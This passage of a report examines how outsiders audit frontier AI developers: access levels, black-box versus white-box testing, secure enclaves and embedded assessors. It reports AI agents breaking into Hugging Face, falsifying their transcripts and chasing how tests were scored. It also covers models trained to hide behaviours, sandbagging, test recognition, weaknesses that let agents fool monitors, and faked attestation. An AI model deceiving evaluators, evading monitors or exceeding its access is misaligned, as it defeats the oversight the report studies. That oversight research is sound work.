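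After three weeks of testing, an auditor at AAL-1 might report no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being tested is the one on sale. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the company's use of computing power with the models it has disclosed, since a large unexplained amount could mean a hidden training run. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

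They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with a leading developer's revenue, but they would be a noticeable expense for a public institute that had to pay for several audits a year.

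The recommended minimum is modest. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception, so a clean AAL-1 audit shouldn't do much to reassure someone who already distrusts a company. The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon, and they called AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

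Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that even the few evaluators with more access than ordinary users faced tight limits. The deepest collaborations with METR and Apollo Research involved only remote testing, some confidential documents, chains of thought, helpful-only model versions, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. When developers shared a model's reasoning, they sometimes provided a few fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind every answer.

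Evaluators couldn't always be sure which model they were testing. Some developers updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy. Brundage and colleagues relied partly on their own experience where they found no published source, so outsiders can't check all of these claims. The confidential contracts that govern most evaluations make a better survey difficult.

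Access improved during 2026, at least for METR. From February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Like AAL-2, this exercise looked beyond a single product. METR ran a second one from August to October. METR and others also began to get employee-like access inside companies.

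But these arrangements were still unusual in September, when *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators still tested models through a remote interface, though some now had helpful-only versions or internal models. Illinois has also passed a requirement that large frontier developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety policies. That audit will require records and interviews more than access to a model.

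Cooperation is also concentrated in a few companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR worked with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

### What the European code might require

The European code says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues try to do so with three access levels, which cover the model, information about it and the time available:

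- Access Level 1 provides black-box access to helpful-only versions and earlier versions of the model, with visible reasoning and the option to switch off safety filters. Evaluators also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), an outline of the training data, details of the safeguards and at least 20 business days.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of the model's words, the responses of its safety filters and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests.
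- Access Level 3 adds full access to the model's internal activity and filters, a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the second for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. They think companies could provide the second level now without serious security risks. The third level might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation results.

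Even the first level is well above what most evaluators had at the end of 2025, so enforcing it would be a large improvement. But the link to the code is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, which they admit is open to dispute. They also had to judge current practice from public information.

Some kinds of access can partly make up for others. Seeing a model's probabilities reduces the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But a full description of the training data won't let a black-box tester find a well-hidden flaw.

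Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A team with fine-tuning access could misuse the model or leak a method for defeating its safeguards, and outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it outputs. Developers can protect this information through measures such as "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run their analyses on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

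### The dispute over black-box testing

Technology companies were defending black-box testing before chatbots became popular. In 2021, while lobbying over the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Much of the current argument for deeper access comes from their 2024 paper.

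Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box testers, who see only a model's outputs, have to guess which ones matter. These testers also can't examine the model separately from its filters, or tell whether the developer has fixed a problem or merely trained the model to pass the test. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, and that methods for reading those internals are still imperfect. They want evaluators to use both kinds of testing because the two find different failures.

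The bluntest reply came a month later in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms. It argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people. If a hospital's system consistently treats black patients worse, the post says, its internal reasoning doesn't matter. The engineers who will fix the system should find out why it does harm, and an auditor who did both jobs would have a conflict of interest. The post also argues that black-box auditors don't have to guess at inputs, because they can use historical records of how a system treated real people.

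This is convincing for a system that has already made thousands of similar decisions about loans or patients. But an unreleased model has no historical record of helping with biological attacks, and waiting for one would be dangerous. The failure that matters may also be extremely rare. Suppose someone has trained a model to act against its user whenever a certain three-word sequence appears in its input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences (50,000³), so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on secret flaws of this kind, concludes that black-box testing is insufficient for national security and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

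*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes the middle position that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access works on any type of model and gives evidence of how the actual system behaves, whereas documents describe what the developer intended. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong for frontier models, which may recognise a test, and it also fails if the developer later changes the system.

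### Whether more access gives better evidence

The best experimental test of white-box tools so far produced unfavourable results for them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often at least one of its ten guesses was correct.

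With only an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box and had success rates of 52–58%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for instance by supplying the first words of a reply for the model under investigation to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but slightly lowered it on models with tougher training against confessing. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

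Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often failed to reach the right answer even when they had useful evidence. In one case, a model cheated on programming tests, and a white-box tool gave the investigator a directly relevant clue, the format of programming problems. The investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

These results show that more information doesn't always produce better findings, but they don't show that black-box testing is enough. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning, helpful-only versions or access to training data, which are the kinds of access most likely to change what a negative result means. The investigator was a fairly small AI model, and a human specialist might have made better use of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging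 models.

Models with planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for black-box testers to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often such models put their planted bias into words and how often a black-box investigation succeeded. A model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training might reveal much less.

An institute that can't get everything should ask first for a helpful-only version of the model, its raw reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time for testing. Evaluators already know how to use these, and each makes a negative result more informative. Access to the model's internals is worth negotiating hard for when the institute suspects sandbagging or a hidden trigger and has specialists who can interpret what they find.

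## Sharing sensitive information with evaluators outside the company

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model could lose the model's weights, its own trade secrets or control of a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Evaluators have secrets too, mainly their test questions, which lose their value if a model trains on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of this for about half of the 31 models it examined. Leaks also put the public at risk, because a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a weapon is dangerous whether the company or the evaluator leaks it.

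*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* describes a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer and the evaluator each need something the other wants to hide. The developer seldom needs to read the test questions, but it wants to know that people using a model without safeguards are staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch what they type, which reveals the questions. Because most access is voluntary, a developer can reject terms it dislikes, so existing arrangements tend to protect its secrets better than the evaluator's.

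### Contracts and promises not to log

Nearly every evaluation starts with a confidentiality agreement. It specifies what each side may see, which staff may see it, when they must delete it and what they may publish. The developer can also limit the damage from a careless evaluator by issuing accounts that expire, opening only the files the work requires and recording who reads them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices and under stricter terms.

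A contract works well against people who have a reputation or money to lose, but it can't stop a leak, and a court can't get stolen weights back. It is also hard to enforce against a developer, because an institute that suspects the developer of training on the institute's test questions would need records that only the developer holds.

Evaluators usually test a model by sending questions over the internet to the developer's servers. This protects the developer, because the model's weights never leave those servers. But the questions arrive in readable form, and the evaluator has only the developer's promise not to log them. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but *Ensuring mutual privacy* found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that a company honours it. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, didn't use their fully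 private questions on OpenAI's o3 model. They used a "semi-private" set whose exposure they could accept.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. That may be true of Google, but outsiders can't check it, and the questions could leak by accident. For example, an engineer might switch on logging to fix a fault, and months later a colleague might add the logs to a training set without knowing what they contain.

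### Review rooms and data rooms

In American patent cases, one company's expert commonly reads the other company's source code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and may take away only a few printed pages. An AI developer could let evaluators read training code, security plans or the records of a decision to release a model in the same way. The evaluator would leave phones and laptops outside, read under supervision and have any notes checked on the way out. According to Charnock and colleagues, document rooms and escorts are routine in other industries.

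A review room protects documents from copying, but the evaluator still remembers what they read. It protects the evaluator less, since a supervisor can see which files they open and work out what they suspect. Reading is also slow, so the method suits a few hundred pages better than a few million. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone. An evaluator would then need a way to check that the summary was complete, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

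Data rooms are better for large collections. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's training data contains a published hacking test. The developer supplies a small fake dataset with the same layout, and the evaluator uses it to write a search program. The developer's staff read the program, run it on the real data inside the company's systems, check the result and release only the number of matches. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that works in broadly this way. The software's users have included the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online.

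The evaluator never holds the data, but staff who screen the results have to keep track of earlier results. If one search counts the matches in 1,000 documents and another counts the matches in 999 of them, the difference between the counts shows whether the omitted document matched. The arrangement also favours the developer, which reads the evaluator's program and can withhold an embarrassing answer by calling it confidential.

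### A secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave can protect both the company's and the evaluator's secrets. It is a protected part of a computer, and the chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip can also sign a report on exactly what software is running, and a remote user can check that report before sending anything. This check is called remote attestation, and the general approach is called confidential computing.

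Suppose a national institute has 200 secret questions about why laboratory procedures fail, and a developer has an unreleased model. The steps below combine the procedure of Trask, Messing and colleagues with the one in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. The two sides agree on the software and on what may come out, which in this case is one overall score. Each builds the software from its public source code and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
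2. They start the enclave on a rented machine. The software inside creates a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it and never leaves the enclave.
3. The institute sends the enclave a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the software's hash and the public key. The institute checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature, that the hash is the expected one and that the number is its own, since a different number could mean an old report. The developer makes the same checks separately.
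4. Now the institute exchanges keys with the enclave. It invents a secret key, locks it with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave can unlock it, so neither the developer nor the cloud company learns the key. The developer sets up a different secret key in the same way.
5. The institute encrypts its questions and model answers with its key and uploads them. The developer does the same with the weights.
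6. Each side reads the code that the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave decrypts everything, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The model gets 92 right. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score of 46% to the hashes of the model and the test, and the parties publish it in a log that shows any later change.
8. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

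At the end of the evaluation, the developer knows its model's score but not the questions, and the institute has never held the weights. The cloud company has handled only encrypted files. Anyone else can check the signed statement without seeing the questions or the weights.

The developer may also want to hide part of the code that runs its model, which makes step 6 difficult. In the scheme described by Trask, Messing and colleagues, the developer can black out those lines if a program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The institute can hide parts of its marking code in the same way.

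Releasing only a score prevents the institute from reading the model's answers to find out whether the model failed or the software broke. If the institute asks for the answers as well, it must guard them, because some may be dangerous. The developer can't dispute a question it has never seen or use it to fix a weakness, and it may be unable to help the institute test the model. After the Alignment Research Center tested an early model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach. *Ensuring mutual privacy* argues that developers could give most of this help without seeing the test, by telling evaluators more about the model.

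### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined tried out an enclave in a deliberately tiny test, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of both. Staff on each side approved the code, and the enclave ran it on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI, in Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher received the result.

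The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving five rows of data. The researcher could see the model's design, though not its weights. A developer would not accept revealing the design of a secret model. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but it did not protect any real secrets.

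In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The questions came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test for harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the responses. In AVERI's test, its own staff decrypted and marked the responses.

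Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge the gaps. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild all of the enclave's software to confirm its hash. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company not conspiring with the chip's manufacturer against the user. That is easy to believe when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here Google was also the developer. The pilot protected AVERI well against an accidental leak, but much less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the questions.

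Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech have shown how a data centre's owner might fake attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory to extract the keys that sign the reports. An attacker could then run an AI model with no protection while the reports showed a genuine enclave. The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers lack but the data centre's owner has. An institute with very sensitive questions should therefore insist on a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

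Someone also has to check the enclave's software. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system that uses similar technology. A small institute couldn't repeat that for every test, but many evaluators could rely on one review of the same software. Standard software is beginning to appear. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a shared platform that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods that it expects to inform voluntary standards.

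### Speed and cost

The accounts of both pilots put the slowdown from an enclave at under 5%, but neither pilot measured it, and the figure in the 2026 account came from Nvidia. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on the type of cloud machine that Google used. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for a confidential computing company, report a smaller slowdown on newer chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

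Cryptographic proofs are an alternative that doesn't require trusting the chip's manufacturer. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model and then proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports the resources an earlier system needed to do this.

| Source | What ran | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave on ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on an AI chip |
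| Wang and colleagues | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on one H100 | 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second, and a 22% and 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | Various models on one to eight Nvidia B200 chips | 1–3% lower speed when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Cryptographic proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model | About 72 times the normal time to process a prompt |

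These costs are affordable for enclaves on AI chips. A 17% loss of speed means paying for about 20% more machine time (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20), so a test that normally costs $200,000 would cost about $241,000. *FlashProve-Next* cites a study in which the loss on an H100 was 15.4% for one request at a time but only 2.9% for 64 at once. A set of short questions, which an institute can run together, should therefore cost less to protect than a single agent working for days. Proofs, by contrast, are still far too slow for a large evaluation.

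Model size is a harder limit. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take the memory of 13 H100s, and the Google pilot used one H100. The eight chips in Asad and Grunseid's machine have about 1,460 gigabytes of memory in total, so one protected machine could now hold such a model. Neither they nor the pilots tested an enclave spread over several machines, which the largest models may need.

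### Which model, and who approves the test

An attestation report can prove which file the enclave loaded, but not that customers will get the same model. The developer could submit a more cautious version for the test and sell another. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. *Ensuring mutual privacy* points out that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

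Evaluators can compare the public product's answers with samples from the model they tested. But according to *FlashProve-Next*, such comparisons fail if the company switches models for 20% of requests or fewer. As a stricter check, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also serve its customers from enclaves, which would refuse to load a model whose hash didn't match the one in the public log. Customers would receive a signed statement with every answer.

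This would establish whether the weights are the same, but the whole product would have to run in enclaves. Even a trivial update would change the hash and leave the new version without a valid audit. The method also would not cover the filters and standing instructions around the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy* suggests giving every version of a model an arbitrary identification number as an easier first step. Evaluators and customers could then at least tell whether the developer claims they are using the same version.

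People still have to decide who approves the test, whatever technology they use. In both pilots, each side had to agree to the code, so each had a veto. A developer could use its veto to protect a trade secret or to avoid an awkward question, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Whoever rents the enclave can also switch it off, although they shouldn't be able to see how the test is going.

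A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and decide what to run. *Ensuring mutual privacy* discusses this option but says developers would probably resist giving up control, and the intermediary would have to earn both sides' trust. A simpler remedy would be an access agreement that states the grounds on which a developer may refuse a request, sets a deadline for its answer and lets the evaluator publish the number of refusals.

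Secrecy also makes supervision harder. After the containment failures of 2026, Anthropic and the UK institute both concluded that a person or an automated system should monitor tests of dangerous agents as they run. An enclave that releases only a final score would hide an agent's misbehaviour until the test ended, and encrypting the enclave's memory does not stop the agent from reaching the internet. Evaluators running these tests need a live view of what the agent does, a way to stop it and a sandbox inside the enclave. It is safer to start with question-and-answer tests.

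### Agreeing in advance what evaluators need

Before choosing between a contract, a review room and an enclave, the two sides have to know what the evaluator needs to see, and often they don't. The UK government found that firms hold back information that evaluators need and are also at risk of handing over information they don't. Both problems can arise when a company has no list of what the evaluator needs. For example, a cautious lawyer might refuse every request because any file could contain a trade secret, while a helpful engineer might send the whole folder, including customers' personal data.

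An evaluator testing hiring software for bias, for example, needs the software's decisions and the groups that applicants belong to, but probably not the applicants' names or the model's weights. A company that knows this beforehand can prepare a small, safe file and has less excuse for refusing to share it.

The government's roadmap sorts the information into five kinds:

- the limits of what the system is for
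- its inputs and outputs
- its algorithm and parameters
- the company's arrangements for monitoring and changing it
- documents about how the company governs it

Britain's assurance consortium is supposed to map which of these each type of assurance requires, and guidelines for companies are supposed to follow. The government says it will explore ways to get firms to adopt the guidelines.

A similar map for frontier models could match each question to a method of sharing. Evaluators would run secret test questions in an enclave, search the training data through a data room and read the plans for protecting the weights in a review room. A confidentiality agreement may be enough for decision records and staff interviews.

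Trask, Messing and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck in double-blind tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards, so that the parties have less to negotiate, and a liaison at each developer to coordinate the work.

Developers might treat such a map as the most they have to share. Evaluators often learn what they need only after a first result surprises them, so the guidelines should let them ask for more information if they explain why they need it.

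## Evaluators who work inside the company

Review rooms, data rooms and enclaves suit evaluators who already know which documents they want to read or which test they want to run. Some questions about a developer are harder to specify in advance. Suppose a company has AI agents write much of its code and uses another AI model to monitor them for sabotage. To find out whether anyone would notice a harmful action in time, an evaluator has to see how the agents, the monitor and the staff who read its warnings work together day to day.

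In a September paper, Charnock and colleagues define embedded assessments as evaluations in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

### Visitors, contractors and bank examiners

Embedded evaluators have accounts on the company's systems, can run their own tests and can come back the next morning with another question. Visitors on a site visit see what the host decides to show them and soon go home. Embedded evaluators also reach their own conclusions and normally publish them, unlike contractors, who may have the same desk and laptop but do the work the company asks for and hand over the results.

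Evaluators who work inside an AI company most closely resemble bank examiners, a comparison Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 when he promised to admit outsiders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American regulator, keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and the country's slaughterhouses can't kill animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. All these inspectors have a legal right to be there, while AI evaluators have only the developer's consent, so the comparison fits the evaluators' working conditions much better than their powers.

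### The argument for going inside

The monitoring example shows what remote testing can miss. Suppose the developer lends its monitor to outside testers, who find that it recognises 90% of harmful actions. If the monitor covers only 80% of the agents' actions, and staff read only half of its warnings in time to act, the company will stop just 36% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). The outside testers would learn only the first of these hypothetical figures.

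The developer could build a copy of the whole setup for remote testers. But the testers would have to trust that the copy was accurate, and it would soon go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the models' tools and permissions. Charnock and colleagues add that agents working inside a company may have fewer restrictions than the public product and may be able to reach model weights or start training runs. Some of these models are never released, so testing before release would miss them.

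Evaluators inside the company can also watch a model change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stretch of training. A model may later stop writing this but still behave differently under test. Someone who sees only the finished version would have no sign of this, but an evaluator with versions saved during training could trace when it began.

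Having evaluators work in a developer's offices can also improve security. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and attackers can steal these. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, although the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information got out. When evaluators work on site, the developer can control their equipment and check what they take away, as it would in a review room.

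### The first two cases

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some concerned how much activity the monitors covered, and others how easily an agent could fool them. METR called one weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the argument that some problems are visible only from inside a company. But one person could cover only part of the system, and the published account doesn't mention any test of whether warnings reached the right staff in time. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up.

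In the second case, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, arranged to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They extended the investigation to six days, spread over July and August, because they had more questions and had found limitations in early versions of their report.

They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, far too much to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. Among other things, they concluded that a drive to understand how the test was scored was one of the main motivations of the agents being tested.

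The evaluators couldn't question the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Being on site helped somewhat, because they could ask how OpenAI had put the data together and request a fuller set, but they still depended on OpenAI to supply it.

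### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send assessors. Two of them have published some details of OpenAI's terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

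| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff. Other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access | Staff from Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| How long | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Broad risk assessment, with access like an employee's | A set topic for each organisation. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
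| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes its own findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information. METR can disclose that it did so and whether the findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |
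| Delay | METR's first report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance, and can ask assessors to delay publication |

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI told assessors in September that it wanted time to fix problems before anyone published them. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but harder to justify when the finding is about the company's management.

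OpenAI's arrangement is the narrower of the two. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, even though an employee with a serious worry may want to talk without the company knowing.

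OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the lack of a Slack account, because much of the argument for embedding evaluators concerns models that the public never uses. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public won't learn what Transluce finds. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will read it.

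Under Anthropic's broader arrangement, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

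METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

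### Designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle before work starts: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, what terms to sign, what to publish and whom to tell about serious problems.

They recommend first assessing how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. Monitoring is the easiest to assess first because METR has already tried it. When they wrote, they knew of no embedded assessment of the restrictions on agents, and a developer may hesitate to show outsiders exactly how its defences work. Judging whether today's training methods will still work on later models could take as much expertise as the company's senior researchers have.

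Evaluators can gather information from systems, people and documents, and they learn most by comparing what they find in each. For example, they might read a policy that requires every agent to run in a sandbox, find an agent that doesn't, and learn from an engineer that the team made an exception months ago. But employees may choose their words more carefully when evaluators are around, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Internal messages also mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy, which gives a company some reason to withhold them from evaluators.

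A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected. If the developer decides when to invite them, it can wait until it expects good results. A regular schedule prevents this, but staff can tidy up before each visit. Visits triggered by an incident or a large jump in a model's abilities depend on the developer reporting the trigger. International nuclear inspectors and British food hygiene inspectors make unannounced visits, but an AI company may need time to vet evaluators and prepare their equipment.

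Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which avoids most of these difficulties and lets evaluators check whether a fix still works a few months later. They would accept periodic visits as a temporary measure where there aren't enough evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to this than any of OpenAI's pilots.

They propose that evaluators should see what an employee doing similar work would see. The developer could refuse a request for more access, but only for a specific reason that it shares with the evaluator. Transluce has weaker terms, because OpenAI decides what access to grant, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

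Other industries already have rules for letting outsiders near secrets, and AI companies could borrow many of them:

- In banking, the European Central Bank's inspectors work from an agreed scope, in a lockable room, with access that lets them read the bank's systems but not change them.
- In nuclear inspection, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared sites. The country under inspection can send people to accompany them and must consent to each inspector.
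- In American facilities for the most sensitive classified information, visitors hand over their phones and other devices, and cleared staff escort anyone without clearance at all times.

These rules would suit some parts of an embedded assessment better than others. An evaluator can read security plans in a locked room, but a constant escort would discourage employees from speaking freely. A developer needs the right to reject individual evaluators who have a conflict of interest or a poor record on security, but it could also use that right to keep out its toughest critics. Agreed grounds for refusal and a published count of refusals would help prevent this, just as they would discourage a developer from misusing its veto over tests.

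Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control over them. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if that failed.

### Leaks and cooling-off periods

Embedded evaluators will learn things by accident. They may overhear a conversation about an unannounced product or pick up how a company's engineers approach a problem, and exit checks can't remove this knowledge. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a cooling-off period during which departing evaluators can't join the developer's competitors.

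The banking rule cited as a precedent is mainly meant to discourage examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas a ban on joining competitors protects the developer's secrets. Under the banking rule, some senior American bank examiners can't accept paid work for one year from a bank they have supervised. AI evaluators probably need both kinds of rule, but together these would close off many of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year, and organisations that struggle to recruit would have to offer something in return.

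An evaluator bound by a strict cooling-off period might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a rival immediately. A year is also long enough for many technical secrets to lose much of their value, because developers release new models so often.

### Legal exposure

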